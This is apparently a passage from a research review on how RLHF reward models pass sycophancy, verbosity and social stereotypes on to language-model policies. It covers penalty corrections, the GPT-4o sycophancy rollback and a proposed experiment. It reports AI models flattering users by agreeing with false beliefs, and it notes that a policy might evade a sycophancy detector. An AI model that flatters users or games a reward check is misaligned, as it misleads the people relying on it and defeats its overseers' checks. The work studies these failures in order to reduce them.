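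The researchers then divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher and ran best-of-n with a separate supervised model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, since the reward gap was measured on answers from other models. It doesn't test the size of the effect, because an even split of 64 and 64 answers measures only the reward gap, and the shift also depends on how often the policy would agree without any instruction.

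A public PPO model that started from the same supervised model was more sycophantic overall than that model. This is compatible with the finding that correction scored higher on most prompts, because the rule averages covariances, and a minority of prompts with large gaps can outweigh a majority with small ones. The PPO model may have been trained on a different reward from the three in the audit, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the best-of-n test.

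### The smallest correction to the reward

If the reward favours a bad behaviour, the developer could subtract a penalty from every answer that shows it. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that does the job. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, they looked for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. There is exactly one, and it is the optimal policy for the reward

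r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y),

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. With beta as defined here, the penalty is

λ = β log( m₁ / m₀ ), or zero if that is negative.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its other answers. In the first row of the worked example, m₁ is e and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is 1, which cancels the reward gap and returns the share of agreeing answers to 30 per cent. In the second row the penalty is zero, so training can still lower the share to 14 per cent. The correction is minimal because it subtracts the same amount from the reward of every agreeing answer, so the relative odds within each group of answers stay as RLHF would have set them.

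The correction prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what the reference model already had. It also needs a program that reliably detects agreement during training, and a policy optimized against the penalty may find ways to endorse the user's belief that the program misses. Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which limits only the average increase across them. They did not test the correction in training. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n, but that experiment did not test whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

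### Changing the reward and watching the policy

The most direct evidence that reward causes a bias comes from training the same policy with two versions of the reward. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did this for stylistic biases. Like the correction by Fein and colleagues, its method finds the direction in a reward model's internal representation that varies with an attribute such as length, confidence or sycophancy. It then reduces the weight that the last layer gives to that direction, by an amount chosen using accuracy on validation data. For each new dataset, it selects the attributes that affect the scores most, without preference labels.

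They used the original and edited versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model to train two small policies with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the policies' answers.

| Policy | Training reward | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | none | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
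| Llama 3.2 3B | none | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training on the original reward made both policies wordier and more sycophantic. Training on the edited reward made both less sycophantic than before training, without lowering quality. Best-of-n with 16, 64 and 256 answers showed the same pattern for verbosity and quality. The differences in sycophancy are only a few hundredths and are reported without margins of error. The choice of the Mistral model also favoured editing, which improved it more than any of the other four reward models on two of the study's three benchmarks. None of the biases measured was a social bias.

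Changing the reward to reduce one bias can also increase another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token, using four random seeds at each of three penalty levels. The penalty shortened answers, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

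The covariance rule suggests how this can happen. Write c for confidence, L for length and λ for the size of the penalty. Then

Cov(c, r − λL) = Cov(c, r) − λ Cov(c, L).

If confident answers are shorter, perhaps because hedges take up words, Cov(c, L) is negative and the length penalty unintentionally rewards confidence. By the same arithmetic, a penalty on one social stereotype could encourage any other trait that is more common among unpenalized answers.

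Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction to the reward model that worked from one that shifted the bias or did more harm than good, because the trained policy may write answers unlike any in the set. They looked at 30 published methods for removing biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out a shift. They propose measuring several traits in the optimised policy's answers, including traits the correction didn't target. Liu and colleagues partly did this in their GRPO test, where they measured sycophancy and quality as well as length.

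### Rewarding less social bias

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, built a reward model for social bias. Three commercial language models took turns choosing the most and least biased sentences in sets of four, and the researchers converted these choices into scores between 0 and 1. They trained a network of about 0.1 billion parameters to predict the scores, then used it to train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model that had never been through RLHF, with PPO and GRPO. For comparison, they also trained Phi-2 with IPO, a variant of DPO, on pairs of favourable and unfavourable answers.

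All three methods improved the model on tests of toxic text and on BBQ questions that lack the evidence for an answer. GRPO did best on every test, and the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose too. So giving biased answers a lower reward does reduce measured bias, as the rule predicts. It is less clear how far the benefit extends, because the reward model was trained partly on sentences from BBQ, which was also one of the tests, and toxicity covers hostile language better than subtle stereotyping.

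The way GRPO scales rewards also matters for unintended biases. It subtracts the average reward of a group of answers, here four, from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Even if all four answers are biased, the least biased gets a positive signal. But when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, the division enlarges their differences, so a slight preference for the stereotyped answer can count as much as a large difference on another prompt. Under GRPO, how consistently a reward model favours biased answers may therefore matter more than how strongly it favours them.

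### Passing bias from labels to policies

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, traced a social bias from preference labels to trained models. In their task, a model recommends either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men to a person. The researchers varied the person's apparent gender by changing only names and pronouns. When a preference label favoured the recommendation that went against the stereotype, they flipped it with probability q, which they raised in steps.

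Ordinary neural reward models trained on these labels passed the bias on. As q rose, the resulting GPT-OSS 20B policies made many more recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Results for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B were similar. Because the researchers controlled the amount of bias in the labels and held the rest of the procedure fixed, this is strong evidence that the biased labels caused the increase in stereotyped recommendations.

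Policies trained with a second type of reward changed little. For this reward, a language model scores each answer on a list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. The experiments used 89 of 329 criteria based on the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. One criterion measures whether the answer treats comparable people differently, but not which group benefits, so no weight on it can make the reward favor stereotyped recommendations. Biased labels could still have an effect through other criteria that correlate with the stereotype, but in this experiment that effect was small.

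Gaebler and colleagues could also read and change the reward's weights. The reward fitted to Gemma's own preferences gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution that guided those preferences discourages it. They asked models to rate the same text after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. As the penalty on sycophancy increased, the difference between the two ratings steadily shrank. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, and the improvement carried over to written arguments. However, on prompts where the more helpful answer tended to be less safe, a larger weight on helpfulness also produced more harmful answers, as the covariance rule predicts.

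Each of these policies learned to imitate the highest-reward answer from a fixed pool for each prompt, rather than training with reinforcement learning. This makes the rewards easier to compare, but it optimizes for them less strongly than PPO or GRPO would. A policy that writes new answers throughout training might find weaknesses in the criteria that no answer in a fixed pool exposes.

### How much of a preference reaches the policy?

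Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, measured a planted preference at both stages. They wanted a way to detect whether a company trains its models on customers' private documents. They put a rare marker into some documents and gave favourable feedback to answers that contained an odd string of characters when the marker was present. They did this in about 1 per cent of the training examples. If a model later assigns the string a higher probability when the marker is present, its developer has probably trained on the documents.

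The reward models clearly learned the preference. The marker raised their score for an answer with the string by 0.48 on a question-answering dataset and by 0.53 on meeting summaries. After PPO or GRPO, the marker raised the policy's log-probability of the string by only 0.08 and 0.12. Chen and colleagues describe the ratios of the policy increases to the reward-model increases, 17 and 23 per cent, as the share of the signal that survives training.

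The percentages are hard to take literally because they divide log-probabilities by reward points. The closed-form optimum is a better comparison. If the string earned 0.48 more reward than other answers to the same prompt, the optimal policy at the GRPO runs' KL coefficient of 0.04 would multiply its odds by e^12, or about 160,000. The observed log-probability shift of 0.08 makes the string only about 8 per cent more likely. This calculation is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but the policies were clearly far from the optimum.

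One reason is that a policy has to produce an answer before training can reinforce it, and the reference model almost never writes a random string of capital letters. The researchers had to add an explicit instruction to the prompts to make the string appear. The effect also weakened when they planted the preference in 0.5 per cent of examples and nearly vanished at 0.1 per cent. Social stereotypes differ on both counts, because most models already produce some stereotyped answers and a reward model's preference for them can apply to many prompts. The canary result therefore probably understates how much of such a preference a policy would learn.

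Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning weakens the biases of reward models, while Shapira and colleagues conclude that it amplifies bias. The findings are compatible because their baselines differ. The trained policy can be more biased than the model it started from and still be far less biased than the reward model.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The same mechanism has appeared in a commercial product. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in playful metaphors, and later models used it still more. Investigators found that responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

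To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. This comparison estimates the sign of the covariance from the policy's own answers, one task at a time, as the rule requires. The percentage is a share of datasets and does not measure the size of the difference in reward.

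Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so an ideal policy would have changed only there. But mentions without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them, which the rule doesn't explain. The model had apparently learned to use the word more, but not to limit it to one personality. Some of its outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit, and OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5.

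OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to use them. The account doesn't include a training run repeated without the suspect reward, so the evidence for the cause is strong but circumstantial. The case gives researchers studying social bias a reason to test models well outside the situations where the reward applied. It also suggests that removing a faulty reward may not be enough if the model's earlier outputs remain in the training data.

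### GPT-4o and the balance of rewards

A year earlier, an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. The company's early assessment was that together these had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

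When rewards are added with weights, their covariances with a bias add with the same weights, so changing the weights alone can determine whether training raises or lowers the bias. Suppose sycophancy has a covariance of −0.10 with the main reward and 0.20 with user ratings. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is −0.04, and training reduces sycophancy. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is +0.02, and training increases it. OpenAI's launch checks at the time did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the new model in advance seemed to like it.

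## Do models with higher reward show less bias?

There is too little evidence to say. Most studies of social bias or reward measure only one of the two. Barnhart and colleagues measured both for five versions of Llama 3 8B. The version with the highest reward had the weakest covert associations between dialect and personality traits, but the version with the second-highest reward had stronger associations than the model had before training.

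### Five versions of Llama 3

The five versions are the pretrained model, three copies of it trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta post-trained on a far larger scale. Each model's reward is an average over 1,000 answers to prompts from the Anthropic data. The bias scores come from matched-guise probing, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to trait or job words after text in African American English (AAE) and after text in Standard American English (SAE).

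The first table gives average association scores for unfavourable, neutral and favourable traits, in that order. Positive covert scores link the traits to AAE, and negative ones link them to SAE. Positive overt scores link the traits to labels for Black people, and negative ones link them to labels for white people.

| Model | ArmoRM | OffsetBias | Overt trait scores | Covert trait scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
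| Llama 3 | 0.062 | −6.837 | −0.055 / −0.337 / −0.231 | 0.353 / −0.025 / 0.230 |
| with DPO | 0.071 | −6.324 | −0.351 / −0.801 / −0.594 | 0.551 / −0.031 / 0.238 |
| with ORPO | 0.062 | −7.004 | −0.109 / −0.350 / 0.032 | 0.606 / 0.070 / 0.371 |
| with RLOO | 0.064 | −7.098 | −0.177 / −0.386 / −0.321 | 0.426 / 0.003 / 0.281 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.095 | −4.742 | −0.165 / −0.358 / −0.343 | 0.152 / −0.146 / −0.029 |

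The second table does the same for jobs of low, medium and high prestige.

| Model | Overt job scores | Covert job scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | −0.325 / −0.273 / −0.107 | 0.048 / 0.016 / −0.055 |
| with DPO | −0.194 / −0.028 / 0.055 | 0.088 / −0.141 / −0.344 |
| with ORPO | 0.252 / 0.146 / 0.301 | 0.194 / 0.151 / 0.076 |
| with RLOO | −0.367 / −0.396 / −0.263 | 0.141 / 0.135 / 0.031 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | −0.340 / −0.058 / 0.199 | 0.009 / −0.080 / −0.150 |

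Barnhart and colleagues concluded that training barely changed covert bias, because the trend lines kept their U shape, with both very good and very bad traits linked to AAE. But the averages suggest that the bias got slightly worse, since the score for unfavourable traits rose in all three trained copies. In the DPO model it rose from 0.353 to 0.551, which means that unfavourable words went from being about 42 per cent more likely after AAE text to about 73 per cent. The score for favourable traits hardly moved.

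DPO also widened the covert gap between low-prestige and high-prestige jobs, from 0.10 to 0.43. But when the prompt named a racial group, the same model's job scores moved closer to zero. The run that gained reward therefore strengthened one kind of job bias and weakened another.

Llama 3 Instruct gained about four times as much reward as the DPO model. Its covert trait scores are the closest to zero, though most now lean slightly towards SAE, which Barnhart and colleagues describe as a new bias replacing the old one. Its covert job scores are further from zero than the pretrained model's. Meta's post-training also differed from the researchers' runs in data, scale and method, so even the improvement on traits can't be attributed to the higher reward.

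### What the reward check can support

Of the three trained copies, only the DPO model clearly gained reward. Four more DPO runs on Llama 3 support that result. They used a translation of the Anthropic data into AAE, a mixture of that translation and the original, a preference dataset made for the open OLMo models, and SafeRLHF. All four scored higher than the pretrained model on both reward models, with averages of 0.067 to 0.069 on ArmoRM and −6.71 to −6.54 on OffsetBias. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent comparisons would provide, because every run is compared with the same baseline. If the pretrained model's 1,000 answers happened to be unusually bad, all the DPO runs would appear to gain.

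The choice of baseline also matters because the researchers trained these copies directly from the pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to reply like an assistant, which has little to do with preferences between good and bad replies.

The paper gives no margins of error for the rewards. Suppose the differences between two models' scores on the same OffsetBias prompts had a standard deviation of 4, as in the earlier invented example of paired comparisons. The standard error would then be 0.13, so DPO's gain of 0.51 would be about four standard errors, RLOO's loss of 0.26 about two, and ORPO's loss of 0.17 little more than one. On those assumptions, DPO raised reward, RLOO may have lowered it slightly, and ORPO had no measurable effect.

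The paper doesn't report KL divergences, so the changes in bias could reflect drift from the starting model. This concern is strongest for ORPO, which used ten times DPO's learning rate and batches of only two examples. Unstable training could explain why ORPO changed the covert trait scores more than any other method without raising the reward.

RLOO is hard to interpret because of the contradiction, mentioned earlier, over whether OffsetBias or ArmoRM supplied its training reward. The version Barnhart and colleagues published at NAACL 2025 doesn't resolve it. The limitations section refers to OffsetBias, so OffsetBias is more likely. If it was the training reward, training failed to increase it, and the RLOO result can't show how successful RLHF affects bias.

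The same problem affects two of the paper's broader conclusions. One is that Mistral 7B's biases are harder to change than Llama's. DPO shifted Mistral's covert trait associations by an average of 0.044 on matched texts, compared with 0.175 for Llama 3. But Mistral's reward also fell slightly on both scorers, from 0.065 to 0.062 and from −6.823 to −6.873. If the training run had little effect on Mistral overall, that would explain both the small shift in bias and the lack of reward gain.

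The paper also concludes that supervised fine-tuning "calcifies" bias, because a Llama model fine-tuned before DPO ended up closer to the original model's associations than one trained with DPO alone. But the fine-tuned model's DPO run used a different optimiser and batches twice as large, so it made about half as many updates. The paper doesn't report the reward for that run. Without it, we can't tell whether fine-tuning made bias harder to change or DPO changed the model less overall.

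The run on AAE data gained nearly as much reward as some of the runs on standard English, but its associations moved in the opposite direction. On unmatched texts, DPO with the original Anthropic data shifted job words towards SAE by 0.239 on average, while DPO with the translated data shifted them towards AAE by 0.327. The direction of the change evidently depended more on the text in the preference pairs than on the amount of reward gained. The AAE-trained model's measured reward may also be too low, since the earlier dialect audit found that OffsetBias gives higher scores to the standard version of an answer.

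### A correlation from five models

Barnhart and colleagues don't report a correlation between reward and bias. The correlations below are a new calculation from their published averages. For each model and each type of bias, the calculation drops the signs of the three group averages and takes their mean. For covert traits in the DPO model, this gives

(0.551 + 0.031 + 0.238) / 3 = 0.273.

It then ranks the models by this figure and by reward. A correlation of −1 between the two rankings would mean that models with higher reward always showed less bias, and +1 would mean they always showed more.

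| Type of bias | OffsetBias reward | ArmoRM reward | OffsetBias reward, without Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert traits | −0.5 | −0.46 | 0 |
| Overt traits | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Covert jobs | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Overt jobs | −0.8 | −0.56 | −0.8 |

None of these correlations is distinguishable from chance. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and only two of those are a perfect match or a perfect reversal, so a perfect correlation has a p-value of 0.017. If two neighbouring models swap places, the correlation is 0.9 and the p-value rises to 0.083, so only a perfect correlation can reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The strongest of the four correlations in the table, −0.8, has a p-value of 0.13, even before correcting for having picked it from four.

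The figures are also sensitive to analysis choices. The apparent link between higher reward and weaker covert trait bias disappears when Llama 3 Instruct is excluded. Switching from OffsetBias to ArmoRM raises the correlation for overt traits from 0.2 to 0.67. Averaging within three broad groups can hide strong associations in opposite directions, so a different summary of the same probing data might produce different ranks.

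### Bias before and after post-training

Other studies compare bias before and after post-training without measuring how much reward the model gained. An early one, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, found that InstructGPT models wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 but were no better on the WinoGender and CrowS-Pairs bias tests. Hofmann and colleagues studied dialect prejudice in 2024. According to Barnhart and colleagues' summary of that study, publicly available models trained with RLHF appeared to have the strongest covert biases. But those models also differed from the others in size and training data, so Barnhart and colleagues trained their own.

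In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints spanning the whole of training, including OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their main tests were StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, which has 1,677 pairs of sentences that differ in whether they match a stereotype. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, after adjusting for length.

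For the smallest OLMo 2 model, this score rose most steeply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining and then levelled off. Overall bias stayed about the same through post-training, although some types of bias shifted slightly. Between the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, the preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1 per cent in OLMo 2 and 9.7 per cent in Qwen 2.5 but shrank by 8.9 per cent in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three.

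They also looked inside these models to see whether post-training had changed how the bias arises. They first added random noise to the model's representation of the word that names the group, which weakens the preference for the stereotype. Then they restored the original internal state at one word and one layer and measured how much of the preference returned:

share recovered = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy).

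If the preference is 0.20 originally, 0.05 with noise and 0.17 after the repair, the share recovered is 0.8. The layers and words where repairs worked best were nearly the same before and after post-training. Repairing a post-trained model with its base model's internal state worked about as well as using its own state, and so did the reverse. Post-training seems to leave the source of these stereotypes largely in place. The evidence covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It also measures only the likelihood a model assigns to ready-made sentences, which may change less than the answers it writes in a chat.

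The results were different for stories. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at four stages of training by having it write about fictional workers in 15 occupations. When the prompt didn't give the worker's gender, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were higher than the base model's at every later stage: 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a job that the base model split evenly between men and women, these figures would mean women in 70, 73 and 76 per cent of stories.

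Most of the shift came before any preference training, since DPO multiplied the odds by only 1.20 and the last stage by 1.13. Part of the first jump may come from a difference in prompts, because the base model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. The fine-tuning data mentioned women only 7.7 per cent more often than men, which is too small a difference to explain the change.

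Whether this counts as less bias depends on the standard. For all but the most male-dominated jobs, the model wrote about women more often than US employment statistics would predict. Gadhia and colleagues also found that the base model's occupational stereotypes survived post-training, which raised the share of women across jobs but did not remove the differences between jobs. This agrees with the results of Yahia and colleagues.

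The model that DPO starts from can affect bias as much as DPO itself. Ovalle and colleagues measured bias as the gap in negative portrayals between gender-diverse people and men or women. The table shows this gap, in percentage points, before and after DPO.

| Model | DPO from the pretrained model | DPO from the supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 → 10.9 | 14.6 → 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 → 8.0 | 12.5 → 15.5 |
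| Llama 7B | 7.0 → 6.8 | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 → 9.5 | 12.3 → 13.1 |

When DPO started from the pretrained model, it clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models and clearly widened it in Llama 13B. When it started from the supervised model, it clearly widened the gap in two cases and never narrowed it. All eight runs used the same three preference datasets and the same beta.

These eight runs allow a rough test of whether reward predicts the change in bias. If the implicit reward's preference for hostile sentences about gender-diverse people, described earlier, drives behaviour, the gap should increase most in the models with the strongest preference. The rank correlation, also calculated for this report from the published figures, is 0.31. It is positive, as expected, but with eight models the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8.

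In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on political and social opinions that shows why an existing leaning might survive preference training. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built 11 training sets, with one group's answers making up from 0 to 100 per cent of the examples in steps of 10. They then trained models with supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

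On questions that the training data covered, every method exaggerated the imbalance in the data, though the effect was weakest when GRPO came last. The researchers then tried to restore balance in Llama models that already favoured one side. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data restored it regardless of the starting point. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they began, and correcting a model with an extreme leaning required data with a clear majority of opposing answers. When the training sequence included GRPO, some starting models never reached balance with any mixture of answers in the data.

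If stereotypes behave like these opinions, preference data that is merely neutral about a group won't remove a bias the model already has.

| Study | Bias measured | Reward measured |
|---|---|---|
| Barnhart and colleagues | Word probabilities by dialect and race | Sampled reward, two scorers |
| Ovalle and colleagues | Negative portrayals in generated text | Implicit reward on fixed sentences |
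| Yahia and colleagues | Likelihood of stereotyped sentences | None |
| Gadhia and colleagues | Gender and style in generated stories | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Agreement with two groups' opinions | None |

The three studies without a reward measure can still show whether a post-training recipe changed bias, but not whether a recipe that gained more reward would have left less bias.

### Why two correlations can have opposite signs

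Comparing even a large number of trained models could mislead, because a correlation across models measures something different from a correlation among one model's answers. Suppose three models answer the same prompt, and a reward model gives every biased answer 1 point more than an unbiased answer of the same quality. The three models differ in quality and in how often they give biased answers.

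| Model | Reward of an unbiased answer | Reward of a biased answer | Biased share | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 25% | 1.25 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 10% | 2.10 |

Across the three models, higher average reward goes with less bias (the correlation is −1), but within each model, biased answers score higher. Further training on this reward therefore makes bias more common, which someone who saw only the averages would miss. Training model C on it with a beta of 1 raises the share of biased answers from 10 to about 23 per cent and the average reward from 2.10 to 2.23.

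Pooling all the answers doesn't solve the problem, because it adds the two relationships together:

covariance of all answers = average covariance within models + covariance of the models' averages.

With equal numbers of answers from A, B and C, the total is 0.1725 − 0.0850 = 0.0875. It would turn negative if the models differed more in quality.

Models with higher reward can also show more bias even when training reduces bias. For example, a developer might start with a more biased pretrained model than its competitors do and train it harder, on a reward that slightly penalises bias. Training would make that model less biased, but it could still finish with the highest reward and the most bias.

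The covariance within prompts predicts what more training on a given reward would do. The correlation across models describes the models in the sample, including every difference in their data and starting points. It helps someone choose among finished models, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to keep training. Llama 3 Instruct has so much influence on the correlations above because it differs from the other four models in almost every way.

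### How many models would a study need?

A standard formula gives the number of models needed to detect a true correlation ρ at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, meaning that four studies in five would find it:

n = ( 2.80 / z )² + 3, where z = ½ log( (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) ).

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. If ρ is 0.5, z is 0.549 and n is about 29.

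| True correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 7 |

By the same formula, a study of five models has 80 per cent power only if the true correlation is about 0.96 or higher. Two such different measurements are unlikely to correlate that strongly, so a null result from five models was almost inevitable.

Noise in the measurements raises the numbers further. Suppose that 90 per cent of the variation in measured reward between models is real, but only 50 per cent of the variation in measured bias. A true correlation of 0.5 then shrinks to

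0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.34,

and the study needs about 68 models. Testing on more prompts is usually a cheaper remedy than training 39 extra models.

Noise of this kind is common in bias tests. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. The models' overall CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, and the highest and lowest were 3.9 points apart. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the range was 19.4 points, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the gap is equivalent to 14 pairs.

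Scores also vary within a single run. Just after the midpoint of the smallest OLMo 2 model's pretraining, four successive tested checkpoints scored 58.5, 61.1, 59.3 and 58.1 per cent, with no change in the type of training. A researcher who found a 3-point drop after DPO would have to rule out this kind of fluctuation.

Checkpoints from one run can't be treated as independent models. Across 40 pretraining checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model, Yahia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the CrowS-Pairs score and a measure of language skill. They suggest that models learn stereotypes as part of learning which words go together, and support this by showing that the model's preferences match word patterns in its training data. But any two quantities that rise early in training and then level off will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. Reward and bias measured at 40 points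 in one DPO run would have the same problem, and counting those points as 40 independent models would greatly overstate the evidence.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A better study would score reward and bias on the same answers. Barnhart and colleagues measured reward on answers to the Anthropic prompts and bias from word probabilities after tweets, so no answer had both scores. A researcher could instead write everyday requests in matched AAE and SAE versions, sample several answers to each, and have people or a tested classifier rate how respectful and useful every answer is. The researcher could then use the average covariance between reward and these ratings in the starting model to predict whether training would widen or narrow the gap between dialects.

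The main runs could use the ordinary reward with five values of beta and six seeds for each value. This gives 30 runs with a wide range of rewards, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.5 if the measurements are precise and the runs can count as independent. Runs with the same beta will resemble each other, so the analysis should also test whether bias changes steadily with beta. All the runs should start from the same supervised model, because differences in starting bias would otherwise hide the effect of training.

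These runs alone couldn't separate the effect of reward from the effect of drift, since a smaller beta increases both. A second set of runs would change the reward itself. In six runs, the researcher would subtract a penalty from the reward for disrespectful answers to AAE prompts, and in another six would add a bonus of the same size. Each run would save checkpoints so that the researcher could compare ordinary, penalised and bonus runs at equal KL divergence from the reference model. Since those models would have drifted equally far, a consistent difference in bias would have to come from how answers were rewarded.

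The runs with a bonus also act as a check on the experiment. If bias doesn't rise even when biased answers earn more reward, either the training is too weak or the test is too insensitive, and an unchanged score under the ordinary reward is little evidence that this reward leaves bias unchanged. The study of Llama 3 had no such check. The researcher should also decide in advance the largest change in bias to treat as negligible, as in the earlier test of surnames.

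The final scores should come from a reward model that wasn't used in training and that the researcher has tested directly for dialect bias, since Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that a good benchmark rank doesn't guarantee low bias. The amount of computation is manageable for small models. In the earlier comparison of KLQ and PPO, a run with a 1-billion-parameter model took about five hours on four graphics processors. At that rate, all 42 runs would take around 840 processor-hours, plus the processor time needed to rate the answers.

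*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) has already applied parts of this design to video generators. It compares a reward model's preference for showing men or women in each of 42 events with the change in the generator's bias for the same event after training. It also uses versions of the reward model altered to prefer men or to prefer women. The 42 events share the same training, so they don't count as 42 independent models, but they can be used to test whether bias grew most for the events where the reward favoured it most, which average scores can't show. A language-model study could do the same with its prompts. A clear pattern across several hundred prompts, repeated over a few seeds, would be more convincing than one correlation between 30 pairs of averages.
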